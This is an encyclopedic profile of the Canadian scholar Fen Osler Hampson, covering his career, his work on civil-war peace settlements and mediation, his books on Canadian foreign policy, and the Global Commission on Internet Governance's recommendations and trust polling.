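# Fen Osler Hampson: career, scholarship and path to internet and AI governance

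## Education, posts and honours

Fen Osler Hampson is a Canadian scholar of international affairs who teaches at Carleton University in Ottawa. For most of his career he has written about war and diplomacy, particularly how opponents negotiate and how outsiders can help them settle. He has also written about Canadian foreign policy. People interested in AI governance are more likely to come across him through his later work. After twelve years as head of a graduate school, he joined a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), and through it came to internet governance. From 2014 to 2016 he helped run the Global Commission on Internet Governance (GCIG), an international panel under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt. He went on from surveys of public trust in the internet to study what the public thinks of AI.

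### Toronto, London and Harvard

Hampson earned an honours BA at the University of Toronto, where he was a member of Trinity College, and then an MSc (Econ.) with distinction at the London School of Economics, which used that title for degrees across the social sciences. He also earned an AM (a master's degree) and a PhD at Harvard. His Carleton University staff profile, *Fen Hampson*, lists all four degrees, and other biographies agree. None gives the year of his doctorate. He must have received it before Carleton hired him in 1986, and probably some time before, since he held a research fellowship at Harvard in between.

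Hampson's dissertation was probably *Fraught with risk*, a comparison of Canadian and Mexican petroleum policies after the Second World War, though his authorship is not proven. Its argument is very close to that of *Forming Economic Policy*, his 1986 book on energy in the same two countries. The dissertation rejects several standard explanations of energy policy, including dependency theory, which traces a country's choices to its subordinate place in the world economy. It argues instead for political risk aversion, the idea that leaders choose the policies that relieve direct threats to their own hold on office and to the survival of their institutions. On this account, Canadian and Mexican leaders behaved in the same way despite the large differences between their countries. Hampson reached the same conclusion in the book, and explained it by combining the pluralist view of politics, in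 which policy results from competition between interest groups, with the statist view, in which officials pursue aims of their own. He had also co-edited the report of a Harvard symposium on Canadian and Mexican energy in 1981.

He moved into security studies soon afterwards. As a research fellow at Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, now the Belfer Center, he coordinated a project on avoiding nuclear war and on arms control. He was also a senior associate at the Canadian Institute for International Peace and Security.

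### Carleton

In 1986 Hampson became an assistant professor at the Norman Paterson School of International Affairs (NPSIA), a graduate school at Carleton. He rose to associate professor and director of the school's Project in International Security, and later to full professor. He has taught negotiation, conflict resolution, international organisation, Canadian foreign policy and, more recently, internet governance. He has also been a visiting professor at Georgetown University in Washington. He now co-chairs an NPSIA-sponsored policy group on relations with the United States.

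He directed the school from 2000 to 2012, according to Carleton University's *Dr. Fen Osler Hampson Awarded Honorary Doctorate from Trinity College* (2025). Statecraft, where he sits on the advisory board, gives 2002 as the start in its profile *Fen Osler Hampson*. Carleton's date is better supported, because the school is in a better position to know when its own director took office. The Centre on Values & Ethics' profile *Fen Hampson* (2013) also calls him director, and its text is much older than its copyright line, since the books it lists as recent came out in 2000, 2001 or soon after. This fits Carleton's date, but a start early in 2002 would just about fit too.

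Outside the university in these years, he chaired the human security track of the Helsinki Process on Globalization and Democracy, a joint initiative of Finland and Tanzania. (Human security makes the safety of people, rather than of states, the aim of security policy.) His consulting clients included the Finnish and Tanzanian governments, Canada's foreign ministry and the United States Institute of Peace. He also sat on the boards of the Lester B. Pearson Peacekeeping Centre and the Parliamentary Centre in Ottawa.

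Hampson is now a Chancellor's Professor at Carleton University, which is a distinction rather than a separate job. The university's 2022 policy reserves the title for people with at least ten years as full professor and a scholarly record of "outstanding merit with substantial international impact", which at least two external reviewers must assess. Holders serve for five years, can renew once, and get no extra pay. The university expects them to lead research, and expects no more than about a tenth of its full professors to hold the title at once.

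Hampson has probably held the title of Chancellor's Professor under Carleton's earlier rules, which let holders keep it until retirement. Carleton adopted the present policy in December 2010 but left existing holders under the earlier rules. Hampson's profiles do not give the year of his designation, but RightsCon's *Fen Osler Hampson*, a speaker's biography for a conference on technology and human rights, describes him as leaving the directorship while continuing as Chancellor's Professor, which suggests that he had the title by 2012. He still had it in August 2025, longer than two five-year terms would allow.

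### CIGI and Hamburg

CIGI is an independent think tank on global governance in Waterloo, Ontario. Jim Balsillie, then co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, founded it in 2001 with $20 million of his own money. His colleague Mike Lazaridis added $10 million, and the Canadian government matched the total two years later. CIGI's early research was on international relations and the world economy, but it has since moved towards digital technology. Research Impact Canada's *Centre for International Governance Innovation* describes its current mission as influencing policy where "transformative technologies and governance" meet. Those technologies include AI.

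Hampson joined in 2012 as a distinguished fellow and director of the Global Security & Politics programme. According to RightsCon's biography, a programme director oversaw the programme's research and related activities. He had counterparts for the global economy and international law. The GCIG ran during these years. RightsCon and the school's 2025 announcement list him as its co-director, while his Carleton staff profile and Statecraft list him as its director.

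Hampson is usually said to have left CIGI in 2019, but that date comes from an unsourced biographical note and is less certain than the date of his arrival. He was still there in January 2019, when CIGI's masthead listed him as programme director in the final report of a council on refugees that CIGI coordinated. Later that year Ontario's government ended its grant of roughly $3.2 million a year, and CIGI cut 21 jobs. It cut 11 more in January 2020, which CTV News' *CIGI eliminating 11 positions as it refocuses its strategy* linked to a new five-year plan with an annual budget of $8 million. The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence that the cuts had anything to do with Hampson's leaving.

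Some outdated profiles still describe Hampson as a CIGI director. One is his entry in Carleton University's directory of experts, which includes his media work from June 2022. Another is Penguin Random House's undated author page, *Fen Osler Hampson*. His fuller staff profile at Carleton no longer lists the post.

Hampson, a scholar of negotiation, was a visiting fellow at The New Institute in Hamburg in 2022 and 2023. The institute's *Fen Osler Hampson* places him in its programme on "Socio-Economic Transformation" and describes his work as a study of how narratives develop and of attitudes around the world to the internet and online platforms.

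### Present roles

Besides his chair at Carleton, Hampson has two continuing public posts, and neither is about technology.

Hampson is president of the World Refugee & Migration Council, an independent body of more than thirty former heads of government, ministers, diplomats, academics and others who propose ways to deal with forced displacement. It has no power over refugee policy. According to its *About the Council*, it brings senior people together, drafts proposals and presses them on decision-makers. The council began in 2017 as a CIGI project. The University of Oxford, one of whose professors was a founding member, announced that CIGI would coordinate the work and Hampson would direct it. His presidency grew out of his CIGI post and continued after that post ended. The council's main product is *A Call to Action*, the January 2019 report on reforming the international refugee system,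 which it launched at the United Nations in New York.

The World Refugee & Migration Council now lists Hampson as president and Ninette Kelley, formerly of the UN refugee agency, as chair. Lloyd Axworthy, a former Canadian foreign minister, chaired the council from 2017 through 2025, according to its *Council Members*, so the current listing must date from after he left. Hampson has also headed the secretariat of the North and Central American Task Force on Migration, which brings together academics, former policymakers and business leaders to work on a regional strategy for migration from Central America.

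He also co-chairs the Expert Group on Canada-US Relations with Perrin Beatty, who held seven ministerial portfolios, including defence and external affairs, and later ran the Canadian Chamber of Commerce. The group describes its task as developing the main elements of a Canadian strategy towards the United States. NPSIA, the Canadian Global Affairs Institute and the University of Calgary's School of Public Policy support the group. Its members, who include scholars, former diplomats and trade negotiators, publish working papers on trade, defence, energy and the Arctic under their own names. Hampson and Beatty wrote one on the coming review of CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico. The group also issued a joint report, *Broken Trust* (2025), on how Canada should manage an ally it could no longer rely on.

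The group's closeness to government is less clear, but it is safer to describe it as a group of outside experts who address their advice to the government than as an official advisory body. Carleton University wrote in *Fen Osler Hampson Receives Honorary Doctorate from Trinity College* (2025) that the group "advises the Canadian Prime Minister". The group's own description doesn't include this claim, and Policy Magazine's *Policy Series*, which publishes its members' articles, calls it a foreign policy initiative of the two universities and the institute. The group was still active in March 2026, when two members, Rigby and Herman (2026), considered in *Trump, Greenland and the Arctic* what President Trump's threat to annex Greenland meant for Canada. The group's current list, which includes that paper, still names Hampson and Beatty as co-chairs.

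### Honours

Hampson received two of his awards in the first half of his career. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation gave him a research and writing award, which supported a particular piece of work and is separate from the foundation's better-known fellowships, the so-called genius grants. The United States Institute of Peace, a non-partisan body in Washington that Congress funds, made him a Jennings Randolph fellow, which gives scholars time to research and write on conflict and peace. Older biographies call this a "Senior Fellowship" and newer ones a "Peace Fellowship", but it is evidently the same award. The years of both awards are missing, but the Centre on Values & Ethics' old profile lists them, so he had them by about 2002. The profile also lists a research achievement award from Carleton.

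He is also a Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada, the national academy to which scholars elect their peers for distinguished work. The sources don't give the year of his election either. The old profile, which is otherwise thorough about honours, doesn't mention the fellowship, but RightsCon's biography, from about 2014 to 2016, does. The society therefore probably elected him between the two.

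In 2018 the International Studies Association, the main scholarly association in his field, gave Hampson its Distinguished Peace Scholar Award for his work on peace and conflict. In 2022 the association's Canadian section gave him its Distinguished Scholar Award, which goes every two years to someone who has contributed to the study of international relations in Canada.

Journalists' rankings are weaker evidence of standing, but they show how people in Ottawa saw him. The World Refugee & Migration Council's *Fen Osler Hampson* records that *Embassy* magazine ranked him among the 50 people with the most influence on Canadian foreign policy in 2009 and among the top 80 in 2012. Those lists mixed academics with cabinet ministers and lobbyists. In 2014 the *Hill Times*, a newspaper that covers Parliament, ranked him among the top eight "thinkers" in a similar list.

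Hampson's most recent honour came on 25 August 2025, when his old college, Trinity, made him an honorary Doctor of Sacred Letters. Trinity College's *Celebrating Matriculation Convocation 2025* (2025) cites his scholarship in international relations, his contributions to Canadian foreign policy and global security, and his work on refugees and migration. He also gave the convocation address to the entering students.

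Biographies differ on how many books he has written or edited, mostly because they date from different years. RightsCon listed 10 books as author or co-author and more than 26 as editor or co-editor. Penguin Random House lists 12 and 28, his Carleton staff profile 15 and 32, Trinity College 15 and 33, and Statecraft 16 and 34. The "some 48 books" in *Broken Trust* is the sum of Trinity's two figures. Edited volumes make up about two-thirds of each total, and he wrote many of the remaining books with co-authors.

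## Books on making peace and on Canada's foreign policy

Hampson's main scholarly argument is about why some peace agreements in civil wars last and others soon break down. Hampson (1996), in *Nurturing Peace*, argued that much depends on third parties, meaning states, organisations or people outside a conflict who help the sides to reach or keep an agreement. They have to help with the talks and then stay while the sides carry out their promises. The book compares five conflicts, in Cyprus, Namibia, Angola, El Salvador and Cambodia. Hampson considered other explanations, including the timing of talks, but concluded that third parties mattered more.

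The American political scientist Barbara Walter later explained why outsiders might matter so much at this stage. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter argued that fighters often return to war even after signing a full agreement because they cannot enforce its terms on each other. Each side must disband its army before it can be sure that the other will do the same. An outsider who can check on both sides, and protect them if necessary, makes disbanding less dangerous.

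Angola was one of Hampson's examples of a settlement that failed. Kornprobst (2002) describes it in detail in *Explaining Success and Failure of War to Peace Transitions*. The government, run by the MPLA party, had fought the rebel movement UNITA since the 1970s. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the government, while the United States and South Africa backed UNITA. As the Cold War ended, Washington and Moscow pressed the government and UNITA to settle, and the two sides signed the Bicesse Agreement in 1991. It provided for a ceasefire, the demobilisation of troops, a new national army and an election.

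The outsiders then did little. The United Nations (UN) sent slightly more than 1,000 people, 350 of them military observers, and spent less than $200 million, a tenth of what it spent in Cambodia. Its observers had no mandate to check the ceasefire themselves and could only watch the joint government and UNITA teams that did. Superpower pressure also weakened after the signing. UNITA lost the election in 1992, rejected the result and went back to war. It was in a much better military position by then, because the government had withdrawn troops from strategic places under the ceasefire. Hampson called the lack of an adequate outside presence the agreement's "Achilles' heel". He also blamed the winner-takes-all election, which offered the loser no share of power.

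### The debate over ripeness

I. William Zartman, a leading American scholar of negotiation, put more weight on the warring sides and on timing. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) argued that talks can succeed only once the sides see that they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can escalate its way to victory and both are suffering. They must also see a way out, with each sensing that the other is willing to look for a solution. Both conditions depend on what the sides believe, so a conflict isn't ripe for talks if the leaders don't think they are stuck, however clear the evidence looks to everyone else.

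El Salvador is one of Hampson's strongest cases. Several peace initiatives had failed there before November 1989, when the rebels launched the largest offensive of the war. They got into the capital but could neither dislodge the government nor start a popular uprising. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, later wrote that the rebels had learned the limits of their support, and that the country's elites had learned that the army could not protect them. He thought serious negotiation became possible at that point. The sides signed a peace accord in January 1992, about eleven years after the war began, according to Munck and Kumar's dates.

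Southern Africa is just as good an example. Chester Crocker, the US assistant secretary of state for Africa, spent years trying to get Cuban troops out of Angola and South African troops out of Namibia. He made little headway until a series of bloody battles in 1987 and 1988 ended in a draw. The mediator was the same before and after, so the change in the war more likely explains the change in the talks. El Salvador and Namibia are two of Hampson's own five cases.

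But both stories come from mediators looking back on a success, and a ripe moment is easier to recognise afterwards. Several scholars have called the theory circular for this reason. Zartman replied that researchers can look for signs of ripeness, such as casualty figures and leaders' statements, without knowing how the talks turned out, but he conceded that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come. Pain can also harden resistance instead of making people more willing to talk, particularly when they see their struggle as sacred.

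The two theories overlap a good deal. Zartman claimed only that ripeness is necessary for negotiations to begin, and listed *Nurturing Peace* among the studies that had used or tested the idea. He also accepted that outsiders can bring about a stalemate, as NATO did when it bombed Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995. Hampson wrote that third parties do best when they entrench their role in the peace process, "that is, when they cultivate ripeness". Stover opens *Cultivating ripeness through UN peacekeeping operations* with this line. Zartman and Hampson differ mainly over what sustains a settlement. Zartman thought the sides must come to see an attractive future in the agreement, since the memory of a painful stalemate won't hold them to it for long, while Hampson put more weight on third parties staying involved.

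Angola's second peace agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, signed in 1994, was a good test of Hampson's view because it corrected most of the faults he had found in the first. This time the UN sent armed peacekeepers, supervised the ceasefire itself and chaired the joint commission that oversaw the process. The agreement gave UNITA a share of power. The United States and Russia applied strong pressure, and the Security Council had already imposed an arms embargo on UNITA, the first it had ever placed on one party to an internal war under its enforcement powers. But Angola was back in full-scale war by late 1998, two years after Hampson's book came out. Kornprobst compared both attempts with Mozambique, where a 1992 peace agreement held.

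| | Angola, Bicesse (1991) | Angola, Lusaka (1994) | Mozambique, Rome (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak size of UN mission | Slightly over 1,000 | Over 7,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Armed UN troops | None | Over 6,000 | Over 6,000 |
| Cost of mission | Under $200 million | Almost $900 million | Slightly over $500 million |
| Power-sharing | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Return to war | Return to war | Peace |

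The scale of outside help doesn't explain which agreements held, since Lusaka had more of it than Bicesse and at least as much as Mozambique, but still failed. Ripeness doesn't explain it either. A hurting stalemate preceded all three agreements and helps explain why the sides signed them. But UNITA went back to war once when its military position had improved and once when it had not, while the Mozambican rebels, Renamo, kept the peace even though their position had improved.

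Kornprobst's own explanation was that the help has to suit the conflict. UNITA had diamonds, and shipped more than $100 million worth to Europe and Israel in two months after the first agreement collapsed. Peace meant handing the diamond areas to its enemy. Renamo had no such income, and Mozambique was exhausted by drought and war. Its income per head had fallen from $270 in 1985 to $65 in 1992. Renamo mostly wanted to gain financially from peace. It obstructed the process until mid-1993, when donors set up a fund to help turn it into a political party. From September it received $300,000 a month, and by November the political commissions it had blocked were working.

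This evidence counts against the strong version of Hampson's argument, in which enough outside help makes peace likely whatever the conflict. It fits a weaker version better, since outside money and attention did rescue the Mozambican settlement, and nothing in the comparison shows that it would have survived without them. Hampson could also argue that the help in Angola was still inadequate because the embargo on UNITA was largely ineffective. But if the only test of adequate help is whether peace lasts, his theory becomes circular, which is also what critics say of ripeness. The Angolan war finally ended in 2002, after government troops killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi.

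Hampson's choice of cases is another weakness. He studied conflicts in which third parties were prominent, which makes it hard to tell how settlements do without them. Kornprobst noted that he left out South Africa, which made one of the most remarkable transitions of the period without extensive outside involvement. Hartzell and Hoddie avoided this problem by examining every negotiated civil war settlement from 1945 to 1999. They found that peace was more likely to last when former enemies divided or shared power in several areas, including the army, the economy and territory. Angola's second agreement and Mozambique's are exceptions, but two exceptions don't disprove a tendency across many wars.

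Hampson and Zartman later wrote a book together, *The Global Power of Talk* (2012), about negotiation as a tool of American foreign policy.

### Many states and many mediators

Hampson had earlier studied negotiations among many governments in *Multilateral Negotiations* (1995), to which the trade specialist Michael Hart contributed. Most theories of bargaining describe talks between two sides, but a treaty on trade or the environment may involve a hundred governments, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. Hampson treated such talks as coalition-building. States with similar interests form groups, which reduces the number of positions, and the groups then look for a package that enough of the others can accept. International organisations and private groups also take part. The book's examples come from arms control, trade and the environment.

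His long collaboration with Crocker, the former American mediator, and Pamela Aall of the United States Institute of Peace applied a similar interest in numbers to mediation, which is negotiation between opponents with a third party's help. *Nurturing Peace* had shown why outsiders should stay. *Herding Cats* (1999), which the three edited, is about what happens when there are a lot of them. As Crocker, Hampson and Aall explained in their *Introduction*, the end of the Cold War freed the UN and regional organisations to mediate more often, and charities and religious groups were already present in many war zones. None of them had to take orders from the others. A lead mediator could only persuade them to cooperate, which is where the cats come in. (The editors took the phrase from Richard Solomon's chapter on Cambodia.)

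They used the term "multiparty mediation" for several mediators working at once, for mediators who follow one another over the life of a conflict, and for bodies such as the UN that themselves represent many states. Handovers between mediators are especially risky because a settlement can end up "orphaned", with nobody responsible for keeping it on track. Hampson argued that this had happened in Angola.

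The book's 21 case chapters, from Northern Ireland to the South China Sea, are mostly by the mediators themselves, including de Soto and James Baker, the former US secretary of state. The chapters are good evidence of how mediators think and what gets in their way, but weaker evidence that mediation works, since the mediators are judging their own efforts and can't know what would have happened without them.

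The editors used these accounts to identify three conditions for success that they thought other writers had neglected. In *Rising to the Challenge of Multiparty Mediation*, Crocker and colleagues named them as the readiness of mediators and their institutions, the mediator's personal relationship with the warring parties, and the wider policy that the mediation serves. The first is a useful addition to the ripeness debate because a conflict may be ripe when no mediator is ready to act. USIP's reading list *More on... Ensuring Conflict Ripeness* notes that a mediator may also be ready when the conflict is not ripe.

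*Taming Intractable Conflicts* (2004), which the three wrote together, deals with wars that have resisted settlement for years. Mediation had become very crowded by then. *The Mediator's Environment* (Crocker, Hampson and Aall, 2004), a chapter of that book, cited a count of about 400 separate instances of mediation in the Balkans since the early 1990s. Having several mediators can help, because a charity may get a hearing when governments cannot, and a powerful state can apply pressure that charities lack the power to apply. But the warring parties can also look for whichever mediator seems to favour them, and the mediators can blame each other when talks fail.

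Crocker and colleagues also compared what different mediators bring to a negotiation. Richard Holbrooke, who negotiated the 1995 Dayton accords on Bosnia for the United States, could draw on American rewards and threats and on NATO's recent bombing. A UN mediator has more legitimacy but works with a divided Security Council and little money. Someone from a private organisation is freer to act but has to rely on persuasion, help from others and luck.

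The chapter sharply criticizes how governments use the idea of ripeness. Officials may decide that a conflict will never end because it is intractable, and that it must be intractable because it hasn't ended. Crocker and colleagues called this reasoning circular and "an easy excuse for outsiders to do nothing". Zartman would not have disagreed, since he had quoted Crocker's advice that mediators facing an unripe conflict should stay in touch with both sides, float new ideas and prepare the ground. By then the debate had moved from whether timing or outside help matters more to what outsiders should do while they wait.

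### Human security

Hampson also raised the question of whose safety intervention should protect. In *3rd-Party Roles in the Termination of Intercommunal Conflict*, Hampson (1997) compared four schools of thought about third parties. Two were forms of realism that focused on the security of states. A psychological school focused on the security of people and societies, and the fourth focused on how states govern.

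He returned to the subject in *Madness in the Multitude* (2002), written with four contributors. Human security had become a theme of Canadian diplomacy under Lloyd Axworthy in the late 1990s, when Canada led the campaign for a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Hampson distinguished three uses of the term: human rights and the rule of law, the protection of civilians from violence, and a much broader freedom from poverty, disease and environmental damage. He also treated human security as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it. Governments are therefore tempted to let others pay, and together they provide too little of it.

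The year before, in his well-known criticism *Human Security* (2001), the political scientist Roland Paris had argued that the idea was so broad and vague that it gave governments little help in setting priorities and researchers no clear subject to study. Hampson's three meanings partly answer this, since they make it possible to say which one a speaker has in mind, but they don't settle which one a government should put first. Taylor Owen, another Canadian scholar, replied more directly in 2004. He proposed limiting the term to threats severe enough to put people's lives at risk, whatever their cause. That makes the idea more manageable, although somebody still has to decide how severe a threat must be.

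### Canada, the United States and China

Hampson's books on Canada are more practical and address a wider public. He wrote two of them with Derek Burney, who had been chief of staff to Prime Minister Brian Mulroney and then ambassador in Washington. In *Brave New Canada* (2014) they argued that economic power was moving towards Asia and other emerging markets, and that Canada relied too heavily on the United States. They said it should seek new customers and partners and be more ambitious in its diplomacy. This was a notable change of emphasis for Burney, who had helped to negotiate Canada's free trade agreement with the United States.

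*Braver Canada* (2020) is gloomier. Donald Trump was president, the United States had imposed tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and relations with China were very bad. Burney and Hampson argued that Canada could no longer count on American leadership or on the international rules that had protected it, and would have to do more for itself. Hampson's later work on *Broken Trust* (2025) continues this line of thought.

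Canada had tried this before. In 1972 its government adopted the "Third Option", a policy meant to reduce the country's dependence on the United States, but the American share of Canadian exports rose over the next three decades. Companies sell to the large, rich market next door because it is cheaper and easier, and governments have limited means of changing that. China, the largest alternative market, had also become risky.

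*The Two Michaels* (2021), by Hampson and the journalist Mike Blanchfield, is about that risk. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver's airport. She was the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei and the daughter of its founder. The United States had asked for her extradition on charges that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat working for the International Crisis Group, and Michael Spavor, a businessman who organised trips to North Korea. China later charged both with espionage. It denied that their cases were connected to Meng's, but freed them on 24 September 2021, the same day that she flew home after reaching an agreement with American prosecutors.

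Blanchfield and Hampson treat the affair as part of a struggle between the United States and China for control of digital technology. Huawei was a leading supplier of equipment for 5G mobile networks, and Washington was pressing its allies to exclude it from theirs because it feared Chinese spying. Canada was caught between the two countries. It had a treaty obligation to consider the American request, and its citizens suffered as a result. The book brings together Hampson's interests in diplomacy, Canada's place between larger powers, and internet security, which he had been working on since 2014.

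*The Two Michaels* was a finalist for the 2022 Shaughnessy Cohen Prize, a Canadian award for political writing. In its citation, reproduced on the Writers' Trust page *Fen Osler Hampson*, the jury called the book "a blend of legal drama and spy caper" and "impeccably sourced", and said that it points to the difficult choices ahead for Canadian foreign policy. Canada made one of those choices in May 2022, when it announced that it would ban Huawei from its 5G networks. The book also won the Ottawa Book Award for non-fiction, and the *Hill Times* listed it among the 100 best books of 2021. In 2015, Hampson had been a finalist for the Donner Prize, an award for books on Canadian public policy. Judging by the date, that was probably for *Brave New Canada*.

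## The Global Commission on Internet Governance and the case for shared control

Hampson doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he turned to the internet, but the order of events is clear. He took over CIGI's security programme in 2012. That December, governments met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty and split over whether they should have a larger role in running the internet. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the United States and its allies were secretly collecting people's online communications on a vast scale. Seven months later CIGI and Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, launched the GCIG.

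Internet governance means the rules, institutions and technical decisions that keep the internet running and shape its use. No single body is in charge of it. Private companies own most of the cables and equipment. Engineers agree on technical standards in open groups, and ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the domain name system. In 2013 ICANN still did part of this work under a contract with the US government, which many other governments resented.

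Snowden's disclosures made American leadership harder to defend. Carnegie Council's *The Global War for Internet Governance* (2014), the record of a talk, contrasts them with an earlier speech in which Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, urged American companies to resist repressive governments' demands for surveillance and censorship. According to Cybil Portal's *Global Commission on Internet Governance (GCIG)*, an entry in a database of cybersecurity projects, the commission was set up because authoritarian states were campaigning for more control and the surveillance revelations had damaged trust.

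The two think tanks announced the commission on 23 January 2014 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Carl Bildt, then Sweden's foreign minister, chaired it. In the launch statement, CIGI (2014) promised a "comprehensive stand" on the future of multistakeholder governance, in which states share decisions with companies, engineers and civil society. It also hoped to give a "rallying point" to states that wanted a free and open internet. The commission had therefore taken a side before it began work, and its conclusions are better read as advocacy backed by research than as the findings of a neutral inquiry.

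Hampson was a commissioner and, with Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, co-director of the Global Commission on Internet Governance. The launch statement listed both among the first 25 members, and the final total of 29 includes them. *One Internet* (2016), the commission's final report, names them as co-directors and places them in the secretariat that supported the commission's work and the drafting. Some profiles call Hampson simply the director, which omits Lewis's role.

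### How the commission worked

The commissioners came from government, business, universities and civil society. They included Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist; Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security; and Anriette Esterhuysen, a South African campaigner for internet access and rights. Another member, David Omand, had run GCHQ, the British intelligence agency whose surveillance Snowden had helped expose.

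The commissioners met nine times in two years, in places including Ottawa, The Hague, California and Jordan. Laura DeNardis, an American scholar of internet governance, directed a research network that produced nearly 50 papers on subjects from human rights to the cost of access. CIGI also commissioned two international polls from the research company Ipsos. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that supports research in developing countries, provided some of the money. Its grant helped pay for two meetings, travel for commissioners from developing countries, some of the research and the later polls, according to Hampson's final report to the IDRC, *Improving Internet Governance* (2018).

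### What *One Internet* recommended

Bildt presented *One Internet* in June 2016 at a ministerial meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Cancún, with Angel Gurría, the OECD's head and a fellow commissioner. *One Internet* opens with three scenarios. In the worst, crime, surveillance and clumsy regulation become so bad that people stop using the internet. In the middle one, governments put up digital borders and fail to extend access, so more than three billion people stay offline while others take most of the gains. In the best, billions of new users come online safely and the whole world economy benefits.

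The commission thought cybercrime might cost up to $445 billion in 2016 and, in its worst-case scenario, $3 trillion a year by 2020. Hampson later told the IDRC that the scenarios were predictions of what could happen within five years, but the commission gave no probabilities and said it had drawn them starkly for emphasis. They are more useful for explaining what was at stake than as forecasts.

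To reach the best scenario, the commission called for a "social compact", a broad agreement on what everyone who uses or runs the internet owes to everyone else. The state would keep citizens safe, and citizens would give it the powers to do so under clear laws with checks against abuse. The state would also respect the confidentiality of companies' data, and companies would assure customers that their data was not being misused. The commission preferred shared norms to a treaty because it thought attitudes could change faster than governments could negotiate. It expected good national practices to spread and perhaps, after many years, to become customary international law.

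Its specific recommendations were firmer:

- Governments should not require "back doors", deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities read encrypted messages.
- They should agree not to attack the internet's core infrastructure. The commission thought a ban on cyber weapons was unworkable, since nobody could verify it and the same code can serve for attack and defence.
- Manufacturers should accept legal liability for the quality of their technology.
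- Users of "free" services should be able to pay for them instead of handing over personal data.

The compact is weakest where interests conflict. The Global Commission on Internet Governance denied that it meant "balancing" privacy against the interests of states, and said that the process should produce gains for everyone. But police forces that want to read encrypted messages lose something if companies refuse to build back doors. The commission had good reasons to side against them, since criminals can also exploit a weakness in encryption, but it was still favoring one interest over another. It is also unclear who would hold the parties to their promises. In his work on civil wars, Hampson had argued that outsiders must stay to see an agreement through. The internet has no such outsiders, because any state or company strong enough to enforce the compact would also be a party to it.

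*One Internet* also has a few pages on algorithms, the statistical formulas that companies use to rank search results, choose what people see on social media, and judge applicants for jobs, loans and insurance. The commission warned that algorithms can discriminate without anyone intending it, and that most are secret. It described a week-long experiment in 2012 in which Facebook changed the emotional content about 700,000 users saw, without telling them. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly gloomier ones.

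The commission suggested "algorithmic verifiability", under which a company would disclose enough for outsiders to test what an algorithm does, but not the code itself. It did not want companies to publish their algorithms in full. Google, for example, keeps parts of its search formula secret so that websites can't manipulate their rankings. Verifiability is a sensible compromise, but the commission left it undeveloped. It wanted wide study of the benefits and drawbacks before anyone recommended regulation, and its formal recommendation was only that governments, companies, civil society and technologists should study the effects of algorithms together.

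### Four answers to who should run the internet

Hampson made his own case for shared control in *Look Who's Watching* (2016), which CIGI published. He wrote it with Eric Jardine, a CIGI research fellow who had worked in the commission's secretariat. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, called the book "remarkable" in its *Book Review* (2019). *A Web of Trust*, an excerpt from the book, describes four competing positions.

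China and Russia wanted more government control over the internet's basic infrastructure. The case for this is that governments are already responsible for law and security in their territory, and that material that is legal in one country may be a crime to publish in another. Hampson and Jardine pointed out that many democracies also sought more control, in the name of privacy, human rights, security or prosperity. *One Internet* is less even-handed. It calls "Internet sovereignty" a "misguided vision" whose supporters want to control content, and warns that it would break the network into "national fiefdoms".

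Other governments preferred the United Nations. The obvious candidate was the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that already helps to allocate radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Companies and universities can join it, but only member states can vote. To a country that had little part in building the internet, this can look fairer than leaving decisions to engineers and companies mostly from rich countries. Governments at the Dubai meeting were divided over the agency's role.

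Many engineers and companies thought the existing arrangements were fine. Network operators cooperate voluntarily, the main standards groups are open to anyone, and an open process is hard for one interest to capture. The internet had also grown enormously under this system. The commission accepted most of this but said the technical bodies could look like an exclusive club, and officials and newcomers from other cultures found them hard to join.

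Supporters of multistakeholder governance, many of them in civil society, wanted everyone with an interest in the internet to have a voice. Technical choices can affect privacy and free speech, so these supporters thought neither engineers nor governments should make them alone. This position overlaps with the previous one. The commission described the engineers' system as the original form of multistakeholder governance, and wanted a more deliberate version in which people plan each group's role.

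The best example of shared control was under way at the time. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of the internet's central registers of names, numbers and technical codes, which ICANN managed under contract. It asked ICANN to bring together everyone affected to draw up a plan, and said it would reject any plan that handed that oversight to governments or an intergovernmental body. The groups responsible for numbers and technical codes finished fairly quickly. The group responsible for domain names took longer because its members ranged from registry companies and trademark lawyers to human rights activists and governments. The groups sent a joint plan to Washington in March 2016, and the transfer took effect that October.

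### Trust, inclusion and the polls

Hampson and Jardine's argument for shared control starts from trust. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books, calls trust the internet's "digital social capital". When trust falls, people change what they do online, often in ways that make the network less useful to everyone. Hampson and Jardine argued that users' trust depends partly on whether decision-making bodies seem inclusive to them. On this view, none of the narrower arrangements would be enough.

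Their main evidence was the first CIGI-Ipsos poll, in which Ipsos (2014) asked more than 23,000 internet users in 24 countries and territories how much they trusted six bodies to play an important role in running the internet.

| Body | Trust completely | Trust somewhat | Total, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined body of companies, engineers, civil society and governments | 15% | 42% | 57% |
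| International body of engineers and technical experts | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| United Nations | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| International technology companies | 12% | 36% | 49% |
| Respondent's own government | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| United States | 10% | 26% | 36% |

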